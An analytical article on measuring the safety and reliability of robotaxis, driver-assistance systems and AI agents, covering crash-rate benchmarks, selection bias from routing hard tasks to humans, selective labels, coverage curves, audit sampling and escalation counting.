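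Ride-hail drivers also differ from the general population. They tend to be younger, are more often men and work longer hours, so Chen and Shladover expect them to have a higher risk of crashing. Using them as the benchmark might make Waymo look better than it does against all drivers. Waymo says no public data currently allow a comparison with ride-hail drivers across the outcomes on its hub.

The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and this is the objection that matters most for what "safer than a human" means. Koopman, the critic of Tesla's safety claims, favours a different standard for legal liability, which Chen and Shladover describe as asking whether an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" could have avoided the particular crash. A company could have far fewer crashes than average and still fail this test if its car hit someone a careful driver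 would have avoided. American accident investigators are examining a collision in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. An average over 271 million miles can't show whether a careful driver would have stopped in time.

Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but not through crash rates. Calculating a crash rate for such drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive in that condition, and nobody records this. Chen and Shladover make a similar point about Koopman's standard, and say it is unclear how anyone would apply it in practice.

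As a rough calculation, suppose that careful drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Waymo's reduction would then be 64% against careful drivers, instead of 82% against the average driver. If the analyst also dropped the correction for unreported crashes and adjusted for empty cars using Jang's figures, the reductions would be only 18% and 59%. Dropping the correction for unreported crashes altogether is too harsh, since people clearly do leave some injury crashes unreported. Still, the evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer than a careful one.

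Waymo's cars also get some human help, since they can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations. Their crash rate therefore reflects the software and its support staff together. That is useful to a passenger choosing a ride, but it doesn't measure what the software could do alone.

### Comparisons that need no mileage

Most companies publish few or no figures for driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates. Some have compared the crashes themselves instead.

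*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) draws on reports of 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The main analysis used 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each crash with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar place, on the same type of road, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. They tested which features were more common in the automated crashes than in the matched human-driven ones.

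The odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated cars, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 10.8. For crashes during a turn, they were 1.99 times as high. Every case in the data is a crash, so the method cannot show a higher risk of crashing in those conditions, although Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the results that way.

Suppose that human drivers have 10 crashes at dusk and 90 at other times, and that robotaxis driving the same miles at the same hours have 4 and 6. The robotaxis had 60% fewer crashes at dusk and about 93% fewer at other times. But the odds that a crash happened at dusk are 4 to 6 for robotaxis and 10 to 90 for human drivers, which gives an odds ratio of 6. This ratio makes the robotaxis look worse than human drivers at dusk only because their advantage was larger at other times.

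The dawn and dusk result has another weakness. If the crashes in each matched set happened at about the same time of day, they should have had similar light. A difference could come from loose matching, different seasons, or police and companies describing the same light differently. In the full data, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of the automated and assisted crashes and 4.9% of the human ones, the opposite of the matched result.

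The California data also include crashes in which a person was driving the automated car. Of the 67 crashes in which an automated car rear-ended a human-driven one, 72% happened in manual mode. These results are therefore weak evidence about today's driverless fleets.

Jang made a similar comparison of crashes from 2021 to 2024, limiting the automated cars to those with no driver on board. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding's category includes every kind of turn, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller for driverless cars, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. As with the odds ratios, a smaller share does not by itself mean fewer crashes per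 mile.

A method called quasi-induced exposure comes closer to a rate. It assumes that the more a vehicle drives, the more often others run into it, so the number of times it is hit can stand in for its mileage. In a rear-end crash between two vehicles, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a whole strike once for every time they are struck. Jang found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them, a ratio of 0.121 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23.

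The result depends on the assumption that driverless cars get hit as often per mile as cars driven by people. If driverless cars brake abruptly and so get hit more often, the method overestimates their mileage and makes them look too safe.

Waymo's published mileage provides a check on this method. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle twice and were hit from behind 13 times. That ratio of 0.15 would suggest that they run into others 85% less often than people do. The reduction per mile was 91%, because Waymo's cars were also struck less often per mile than human drivers were. In this case the method made Waymo look slightly worse than the mileage did, although two crashes are too few to be sure.

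It can also be hard to tell which vehicle hit the other. Jang relied on the recorded points of contact, because a language model that read the companies' descriptions recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car hit the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions, so they may have missed some crashes in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle. Leaving out the company with the most crashes gives a ratio of 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. The other companies' cars also seem to hit vehicles less often than they are hit, but the data are too limited to tell by how much.

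## When hard tasks are routed to humans

A robotaxi's record includes every mile it drives, however hard, but the record of an agent that answers customers or writes code often leaves out hard tasks because its company sends them to people. Routing is the rule or habit for assigning tasks to the agent or to a person, and coverage is the share of all incoming tasks that the agent handles. A company can lower its agent's failure rate just by lowering coverage, and standardization may correct only part of the resulting error.

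### A lower failure rate from the same agent

Suppose a company receives 1,000 tasks, 700 of them routine and 300 hard. Its agent would fail on 2% of the routine tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so if it did all 1,000 it would have 14 + 90 = 104 failures, or 10.4%. The company then picks 240 of the hard tasks at random and gives them to people. The agent does the remaining 760 tasks and fails on 14 routine and 18 hard ones. Its measured failure rate falls to 32 / 760 = 4.2%, although its ability has not changed.

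Direct standardization corrects this error by applying the agent's stratum rates, which are still 2% and 30%, to the task mix of the whole queue. This gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%. The method works because the random choice left the agent with a fair sample of the hard tasks.

Few companies route tasks at random. Suppose instead that the router, either a dispatcher or a program, is good at spotting the hardest tasks. The agent would still fail on 90 of the 300 hard tasks if it attempted them all, but 81 of those 90 are among the 240 tasks that go to people.

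| | Tasks | Failures, random routing | Failures, hardest routed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, kept by the agent | 700 | 14 | 14 |
| Hard, kept by the agent | 60 | 18 | 9 |
| Hard, sent to people (what the agent would have done) | 240 | 72 | 81 |
| Measured failure rate | | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Standardized to the whole queue | | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| True rate on the whole queue | | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Standardization now gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15% = 5.9%, little more than half the true rate. It applies the agent's 15% failure rate on the hard tasks it kept to the routed tasks, but the agent would have failed on 34% of those. The router used information that the label "hard" leaves out, such as the vague wording of a request or a dispatcher's memory of similar tasks that went wrong.

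Recording that information would expose the problem but not solve it. If the company split the hard tasks by the router's difficulty score, the 240 routed tasks would fall into strata where the agent had attempted no tasks. The overlap condition would fail and the analyst could not calculate a standardized rate, though having no rate would still be better than publishing 5.9%.

The measured 3.0% is the right measure of how often the agent's current work goes wrong. It is misleading when the company uses it to argue that the agent could take on more of the queue, or compares it with the rate of an agent that had no router.

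### Selective labels

The agent's results on the routed tasks are missing because someone judged that those tasks should go to humans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The recorded outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges chose to release, which makes them a poor test of an algorithm meant for all defendants.

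Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 1983 work on diagnostic tests whose measured accuracy was biased because only selected patients received the definitive test for the disease.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations mislead if they ignore information that the decision-makers had but the data lack. The 5.9% in the invented queue is an error of this kind.

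Collecting more data may not help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that overlap rarely holds in these problems, because some cases are so clear that experts always decide them the same way. If every dispatcher always sends a certain kind of refund dispute to a person, the agent's record will contain none of those disputes, however long the agent runs.

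### Reporting coverage with the rate

The simplest remedy is to publish coverage next to the failure rate. A reader who sees "3.0% at 76% coverage" knows that the agent's record leaves out about a quarter of the work, but not how hard that work was.

A risk–coverage curve also shows the failure rate at other levels of coverage. It comes from research on selective prediction, which studies systems that may decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case rather than risk an error. To draw the curve, the analyst ranks the tasks by how confident the agent or router is, then calculates the failure rate for the 70% of tasks with the highest confidence, the top 80%, and so on.

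For the invented queue, suppose the router ranks the hard tasks in five groups of 60, and the agent would fail 9, 13, 17, 22 and 29 tasks in those groups, respectively.

| Coverage | Failure rate, hardest routed away first | Failure rate, hard tasks routed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (routine tasks only) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 76% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 82% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| 88% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 94% | 8.0% | 9.1% |
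| 100% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The same agent can have any failure rate from 2.0% to 10.4%, depending on where the company sets the limit. The gap between the two columns measures how well the router picks out the tasks the agent would fail.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that two agents with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the agents to qualify at a reliability of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

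Both shares are much higher than infallible reviewers would need if only the average result had to meet the target. We calculate that such reviewers could bring GPT-5.4 to 76% by checking a random 12% of its cases. The statistical margin that the test requires may explain part of the difference. Reviewer errors, or agents that were confident in the wrong cases, could also contribute.

An agent's confidence is useful for routing only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration, which means an agent is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which tasks to send to a person.

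Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, with a smaller area being better. The same paper cautions that a smaller area doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular level of risk. A buyer who can tolerate a 3% failure rate should compare the agents' coverage at that rate.

Coverage also helps distinguish a more capable system from a more cautious one. *MuninAI* (2026) tests language models with and without a harness, the software that controls how the model works. On one set of questions, the harness cut the error rate among attempted answers from 51.8% to 10.4%, while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 41 to 56 per 100 questions (our calculation, coverage multiplied by the success rate). Declining more questions cannot raise that number, so the harness must also have improved the answers.

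In live use, the company routes tasks before the agent starts, so it can draw the curve only up to its present coverage. At 76% coverage, it could calculate what would happen if it routed away more tasks, but it couldn't fill in the rows above 76% because they depend on results the agent never produced. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this gap because their agents finish every audit before anyone decides which ones need review. They can therefore test a different limit by replaying the saved results.

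### Bounds on the missing results

A company that doesn't know how its agent would do on the routed tasks can still calculate the best and worst cases. The agent in the invented queue failed 23 of the 760 tasks it kept. Its failure rate on the whole queue would be 23 / 1,000 = 2.3% if it succeeded on all 240 routed tasks, and 263 / 1,000 = 26.3% if it failed on all of them.

The distance between these bounds always equals the share of tasks routed away, here 24 percentage points. At 98% coverage the bounds would be close enough for many purposes, but at 50% they would be too far apart to be much use. They also don't account for random variation, so a prediction of next month's rate needs a wider range.

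Assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the company is confident that its router sends people the harder tasks, it can assume the agent would have failed on at least 15% of them, its failure rate on the hard tasks it kept. This raises the lower bound from 2.3% to the standardized rate of 5.9%, which is a reasonable minimum even though it was a bad estimate.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) follows similar logic for algorithms that might replace human decisions. It derives bounds for cases where the human decision-maker saw information missing from the data. It gives a single estimate only under stronger assumptions, including overlap and the assumption that recorded features account for any link between selection and outcome.

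Differences between decision-makers can also fill in some of the missing results. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the most lenient judge because outcomes are known for the largest share of that judge's cases. The algorithm then selects the riskiest of the defendants this judge released for detention, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Everyone it would still release has a known outcome, so the analyst can compare its failure rate with the stricter judge's.

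Suppose tasks reach the company's dispatchers at random, and the most lenient dispatcher sends only the hardest 60 of every 300 hard tasks to humans. The agent then attempts 940 of every 1,000 tasks in that dispatcher's queue (94% coverage) and fails on 75. The bounds on the failure rate for the whole queue are 7.5% and 13.5%, a quarter as far apart as before. If the dispatchers specialize in different kinds of work, their queues are not comparable and this method does not work.

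### Auditing a random sample

The strongest remedy is to give the agent some of the tasks that would normally go to people. Suppose the company picks 24 of the 240 routed tasks at random and lets the agent attempt them, with a person checking each result before it takes effect. The agent fails on 8. Each sampled task represents ten routed ones, so the estimate is 80 failures on the routed tasks. Adding the 23 known failures gives 103 in 1,000, or 10.3%, close to the true 10.4%.

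The estimate is unbiased because every routed task had the same chance of selection, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about what information the router had. It is still imprecise, since eight failures in 24 tasks are compatible with a failure rate for the whole queue from about 6% to 16% (our calculation). Auditing 96 tasks would narrow that range to about 2 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

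Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, explain why some randomness is necessary. They want to estimate how well a classifier would have done if it could not decline any cases. If it always declines a certain kind of case, the analyst cannot estimate this from the data, because the classifier could be arbitrarily bad at those cases. If it always has some chance of answering, the analyst can weight each answer by the inverse of that chance, as the audit does by counting each task ten times.

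In one of Choe and colleagues' simulations, two classifiers would have been right on 86% and 74% of cases if they had answered all of them. On the cases each did answer, they were right 86% and 81% of the time, so selective answering shrank the apparent difference from 12 percentage points to 5. Choe and colleagues recovered the full difference by combining weights with a model that predicts the result from the features of each case. With 2,000 cases, this gave an interval half as wide as weighting alone did.

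Under one proposal, regulators would require companies to reveal what their system would have decided in a small random share of the cases it declines. Evaluators and companies would agree on the share. This would let an outsider check the system without access to its inner workings.

An audit costs money and carries some risk. In the example, people must check 24 results that probably include about eight failures, and checking a hard task can take as long as doing it. A reviewer who misses an error exposes a customer to harm that the normal routing would have prevented. In slides on selective labels, IBM Research (2021) treats this as a trade-off between the cost of decisions made while learning and the value of better decisions later.

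Some tasks are too dangerous to include in the audit, such as a payment that nobody can reverse. If 40 of the 240 routed tasks are too dangerous, the audit can still estimate the agent's rate on the other 960 tasks in the queue. Because the agent's rate on the 40 excluded tasks is unknown, the rate for the whole queue has a 4-point range, which the company can report as a bound.

Staff should not be allowed to replace difficult tasks in the sample with easier ones, since that would bring back the selection the audit was meant to remove. The company also needs to decide in advance how to count tasks where the reviewer steps in early. If the reviewer stops the agent out of caution when it would have produced a correct result, counting the stop as a failure overstates the agent's failure rate.

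The company can avoid some of the risk by running the agent in the background while a person does the real work. This suits tasks with a single output, such as a diagnosis or a code change. It works badly for conversations because the customer's next message depends on the reply they received.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that an analyst who has both the system's and the person's answers to a deferred case can measure the effect of handing it over. If the data contain only the person's answer, the analyst can compare cases just on either side of the router's cutoff, which should be nearly equal in difficulty. This comparison estimates the effect of a handover only for borderline cases, so the agent's performance on the hardest tasks remains unknown.

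### Comparing the agent with the people who take its hard tasks

Routing hard tasks to people distorts a comparison between them and the agent. It removes those tasks from the agent's record, which makes the agent look better, and adds them to the people's record, which makes the people look worse.

Suppose that people would do better than the agent on every part of the invented queue.

| | Tasks | Agent's failures if it did them | People's failures if they did them |
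|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 14 (2%) | 7 (1%) |
| Hard, kept by the agent | 60 | 9 (15%) | 6 (10%) |
| Hard, sent to people | 240 | 81 (34%) | 54 (22.5%) |
| Whole queue | 1,000 | 104 (10.4%) | 67 (6.7%) |

After routing, the company sees the agent fail on 3.0% of its tasks and the people on 22.5% of theirs. The people look more than seven times as bad, although they would fail about a third less often than the agent on the same tasks. Restricting the comparison to hard tasks still wrongly favors the agent, because it fails on only 15% of the hard tasks it keeps.

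A manager who looked only at the human team's record would see its failure rate rise from 6.7% to 22.5% when the agent arrived. The people are as good as before, but the agent now does their easy tasks.

The combined failure rate of the agent and people avoids this problem, because every incoming task has a recorded result. Here it is (23 + 54) / 1,000 = 7.7%. For every 1,000 tasks, the company has 10 more failures than it would with people alone, but people do 760 fewer tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the failures cost the company.

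To compare the agent with people directly, the company can define which tasks are eligible for the agent, then randomly assign those tasks to the agent or to people. It can also compare whole ways of working, such as people making decisions with and without help from an AI system. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on new methods for selective labels, discusses randomized trials that make this comparison.

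### Resolution and escalation rates in customer service

Alibaba ran a randomized trial in August 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats by 647 customer-service workers. Alibaba classified 5.8% of the chats as standard enough for its AI agent to handle. For a random group of workers, the AI agent handled these chats while the workers supervised and could take over. The other workers handled all their chats themselves.

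The agent took on 11,069 chats and finished 35.0% without a person taking over. The monitoring software escalated 44.1% because the request was beyond the agent's ability and 8.6% because the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors took over the remaining 12.3% on their own initiative.

A company could say this agent resolves 35% of its chats. If every worker had had access to it and the rates had stayed the same, it would have finished only about 2% of all chats alone (our calculation). Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which chats are in the denominator.

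The most reliable comparison covers all eligible chats, whether or not a person took over, because Alibaba labelled eligible chats for workers with and without the agent. Customers whose worker had the agent gave ratings 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share who came back about the same problem within a week was 2.3 percentage points higher, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points (our calculation).

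Wang and colleagues also compared each type of chat with similar chats that people had handled from the start. When the agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to return, but their ratings were 0.86 points lower. This comparison probably overstates the agent's performance, because its group excludes chats that triggered an escalation, while the matched human chats include some that would have triggered one. Matching on twelve features of the chat, customer and worker cannot fully remove that difference.

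The bias is in the opposite direction for chats that the software escalated because the customer was frustrated. Their ratings were 0.93 points lower than those of the matched human chats, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return. Some of these customers would have been frustrated with a person too, so the agent and the late handover may not account for all of the difference.

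Workers who had the agent received ratings 0.09 points higher on chats ineligible for it, apparently because they could give those chats more attention. An analyst who used these workers' ineligible chats as a fixed human benchmark would miss this benefit.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports both automation and satisfaction for five support agents at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. It measures automation by the self-service rate, which is the share of support needs resolved without escalation to a person, and satisfaction by asking customers after a chat how likely they are to recommend the service. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can usually raise satisfaction by accepting a lower self-service rate, for example by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people.

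| Agent | Change in self-service rate | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Product explainer | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the changes are relative to an earlier version or a control. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall in the product explainer's self-service rate to temporary technical failures.

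Satisfaction and self-service rose together for four of the agents, so Nubank did not get those gains by escalating more customers. The mix of customers may still have changed. Over successive versions, the card-delivery agent gained the ability to reissue cards, which kept more customers with the agent, and to detect frustrated customers and hand them to humans. Handing over frustrated customers would raise the agent's satisfaction score even if it treated everyone else as before.

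The comparison with human experts has the weakness described above. The experts receive the chats that the agent hands over when its confidence is low, so their customers probably have harder problems. The card-management agent's 1.1-point gap may therefore understate how much better the experts would do with the same customers. Gupta and colleagues report only the changes in self-service, not the rates themselves, so readers cannot calculate bounds.

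### How to count an escalation

A task that goes to a person before the agent starts lowers the agent's coverage but does not count as a failure or an intervention. Once the agent has started, any takeover by a person is an intervention. The takeover may also be a failure, or handing over the task may have been the right thing for the agent to do.

| What happened | Intervention? | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
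| The agent reached the limit of its authority and handed over promptly | Yes | No |
| The agent handed over a task it could have finished | Yes | Only if the measure is unaided completion |
| The agent made a harmful mistake, then handed over | Yes | Yes |
| The agent should have handed over but gave a wrong answer | No | Yes |

Some questions in *MuninAI* ask about invented references or missing sources. The correct response is to decline them, so low coverage on these questions is a success. Including them in overall coverage would make a careful system look less useful than one that made up answers.

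In ordinary work, a handover is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of failure, multiplied by the cost of a failure, exceeds the cost of the person's time. If a person costs $6 more per task and a failure costs $40, the agent should hand over whenever a person is at least 15 percentage points less likely to fail. At a company where a failure costs only $10, the difference has to be at least 60 points.

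Language models differ widely in when they hand tasks to humans. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the escalation threshold implied by each model's decisions and found a 38-percentage-point difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Two models of equal ability could therefore have very different escalation rates, and the one that escalated less would not necessarily be better. The tests used only yes-or-no predictions with known costs, so the choice was simpler than in most real work.

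A company can judge handovers directly by having people review a sample of tasks and decide whether each one needed a handover. Precision is the share of handovers that were needed, and recall is the share of needed handovers that the agent made. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports more than 90% on both for an agent that sorts and routes customers' cases.

Precision depends on the task mix, as a crude failure rate does. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test chats need a person, and the agent hands over 450 of those and 50 of the other 500. Its precision and recall are both 90%. If only 50 of 1,000 live chats need a person and the agent hands over the same share of each group, it hands over 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Its recall is still 90%, but its precision drops to 32%.

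Another approach counts a handover as correct if the agent would have failed. Choe and colleagues show that this can give the worse system a higher score. In their example, two classifiers decline the same 40% of cases. The first would have been right on 80% of those cases and the second on 60%. The second scores higher, 0.72 against 0.66, because more of its withheld answers would have been wrong, even though the first is more accurate overall. This score can help tune one agent's handovers, but it is a bad way to choose between agents.

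The timing of a handover can also affect whether a failure is counted against the system or the human. Choe and colleagues cite a federal investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. If the record ends at the handover, those crashes count against the driver. An evaluator can prevent this by counting any failure within a fixed period after a handover against the system. Alibaba does something similar in customer service by measuring whether the customer returns within seven days, regardless of who handled the end of the chat.

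## When users decide which tasks the system gets

Users can select which tasks a system gets even if no company rule routes them. Drivers choose when to switch on a driver-assistance system, and developers choose what to hand to a coding agent. People tend to use a system where they trust it, take over when they see trouble coming, and give it harder work as their trust grows. The first two habits lower its failure rate, and the third raises it.

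Taking over affects failures and interventions differently. Suppose that a system left alone would fail *m* times per unit of exposure, that its user prevents a share *c* of those failures by stepping in, and that the user also steps in *f* times when nothing would have gone wrong. Then

failure rate = *m* × (1 − *c*)

intervention rate = *m* × *c* + *f*

A hypothetical car would crash 10 times in 100,000 miles if nobody took over. With a careful driver, who prevents 9 of the crashes and takes over another 40 times unnecessarily, it has 1 crash and 49 interventions. With a relaxed driver, who prevents 5 and takes over another 5 times unnecessarily, it has 5 crashes and 10 interventions. The car is equally reliable in both cases, but its crash rate is lower with the careful driver and its intervention rate is lower with the relaxed one.

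### Tesla's Autopilot, 2018 to 2021

Autopilot, an older Tesla system, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. From 2018, Tesla published how far its cars went between crashes with and without it. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) compared Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas that had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Over the eleven quarters to March 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower on average.

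But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where drivers crash less often per mile. Tesla did not publish crashes or miles by road type, so Goodall took the missing figures from other studies. In one, which included 25 Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph. In a larger study of 3,500 American drivers, the rate of severe or police-reportable crashes was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways.

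In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate was *x* and its rate elsewhere was 2.01*x*, then

0.93*x* + 0.07 × 2.01*x* = 23.9

which gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall applied these rates to the road mix of the larger study, which was 28% freeway, and got 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The same steps hardly change the manual rate, which goes from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual drivers already had nearly that mix. Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment shrinks Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. In two of the quarters, Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

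This is direct standardization with a borrowed ratio in place of Autopilot's own stratum rates, so the result depends heavily on the 2.01. Autopilot's advantage would disappear at a ratio of about 2.3. Tesla's 2025 data for manual driving imply a ratio of 3.5 for collisions that set off an airbag or similar restraint, which is roughly how the old reports defined a crash. At that ratio, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would have been about a third higher than the manual rate (our calculations). The 2025 fleet differs from the earlier one, so this figure doesn't replace Goodall's, but it makes the 10% weak evidence of any advantage.

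Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers under 25 have the highest crash rate. Reweighting to the national age mix raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. It raises the Autopilot and manual rates equally, because Goodall had ages only for owners as a whole, not for Autopilot users. The age adjustment therefore matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but does not change the 10%.

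Neither adjustment covers everything drivers consider. Goodall notes that some safety features don't work in rain or snow, and that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the freeway, when crashes are more likely. These results are now mainly of historical interest because Tesla changed its reporting categories in 2021 and, according to Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), revised its past reports in January 2022.

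### Tesla's supervised driving in 2026

Tesla's current system, FSD (Supervised), also drives on city streets, but the driver must still watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence file for European regulators, gives North American figures for January to October 2025. The table compares collision rates per million miles for supervised driving and for manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint.

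| Road | Share of supervised miles | Share of manual miles | Supervised rate | Manual rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

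We calculated the last row from Tesla's counts. If supervised driving had the same road mix as manual driving, its rate would be 0.262 and the reduction would be 48% instead of 61%. Road type matters less here than it did for Autopilot, because drivers now use the system on more kinds of road.

Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may influence when drivers engage the system. Suppose that, on one type of road, half of the miles are easy and have 0.25 major collisions per million miles, while the other half are hard and have 1.25, whether or not the system is on. If drivers use the system for 80% of the easy miles and 20% of the hard ones, its rate will be 0.45 and the manual rate 1.05. The system would appear to prevent 57% of collisions when it prevents none. If drivers instead used it for 60% of the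 easy miles and 40% of the hard ones, and hard miles were only three times as dangerous as easy ones, it would appear to prevent 18%. This kind of selection therefore probably explains some of Tesla's 48% reduction, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

The cars may differ too. The supervised figures cover only Teslas with the newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures appear to cover every Tesla with active safety features.

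Even with perfect adjustment, the comparison would be between a driver alone and a driver working with the system. Tesla cites drivers' ability to take over as one reason for the low collision rates. It counts a collision against the system if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. This rule includes collisions that follow last-moment takeovers, but collisions that drivers prevented don't appear in the data.

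When users trust a system more, they may give it harder tasks, which can hide an improvement in its failure rate. The highway share of supervised miles fell from 73% in early 2024 to 62% in late 2025, which Tesla attributes to a major software release. The overall rate of major collisions fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025. We calculate that it would have fallen by 29% if both years had had the 2025 road mix. The 2024 rate is based on only 106 collisions, so the adjusted fall could plausibly be from 12% to 43%.

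Tesla's public safety page reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference, according to Electrek. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features go about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). That is 3.3 times the American average, so the system accounts for at most a factor of 2.4, before any adjustment for road type.

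The American average also has problems. Tesla calculated it from police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and counted every vehicle involved. Some of those vehicles had no airbag deployment, so the benchmark includes vehicles that Tesla would leave out of its own count. Tesla had no comparable national figures by road type, so it split the average into highway and other driving using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. Koopman adds that the average American car in this comparison is more than 12 years old.

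Fixed test routes reduce this selection because the driver does not choose where to use the system. Tesla reports over 230,000 tests on such routes in six European cities, counting each encounter with a feature such as a traffic light or roundabout as one test, with no safety-critical events. Its engineers also drove 793,000 supervised miles in Europe without a collision that Tesla blames on the system. At the North American rate, manually driven Teslas would have had only about 0.4 major collisions over that distance (our calculation), so it is too short to show much.

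### Crashes that test drivers prevented

Companies can use simulation to estimate what would have happened if a driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) for 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained test driver at the wheel.

For each takeover, they started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, using the software the car was running at the time. If the simulated car's path crossed someone else's recorded path, they replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. They counted a contact if the two still touched, however slightly.

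Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, and the simulations added 27 that drivers had prevented by taking over. Schwall and colleagues classify the 47 events as 18 actual and 29 simulated, because two of the real contacts would have been more severe without the takeover. In *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, 4brad says that the simulated events, 62% of the total, never happened. But two of them did happen in a milder form, so the drivers prevented 57% of the contacts.

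According to simulation, more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact. By our calculation, there were therefore at least 29,000 takeovers, or an average of at least one every 210 miles. In the notation above, *m* is 47 contacts over the whole distance and *f* is about 29,000 or more. Counting every takeover as a failure would overstate the car's failures several hundredfold.

The test drivers also changed which kinds of crash appear in the record. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 were real, and in all 14 another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which its test driver could do little to prevent. Of the 15 contacts with crossing or turning vehicles, 14 occurred only in simulation, so someone who looked only at the real contacts would conclude that the car had almost no trouble with crossing traffic. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag also occurred only in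 simulation.

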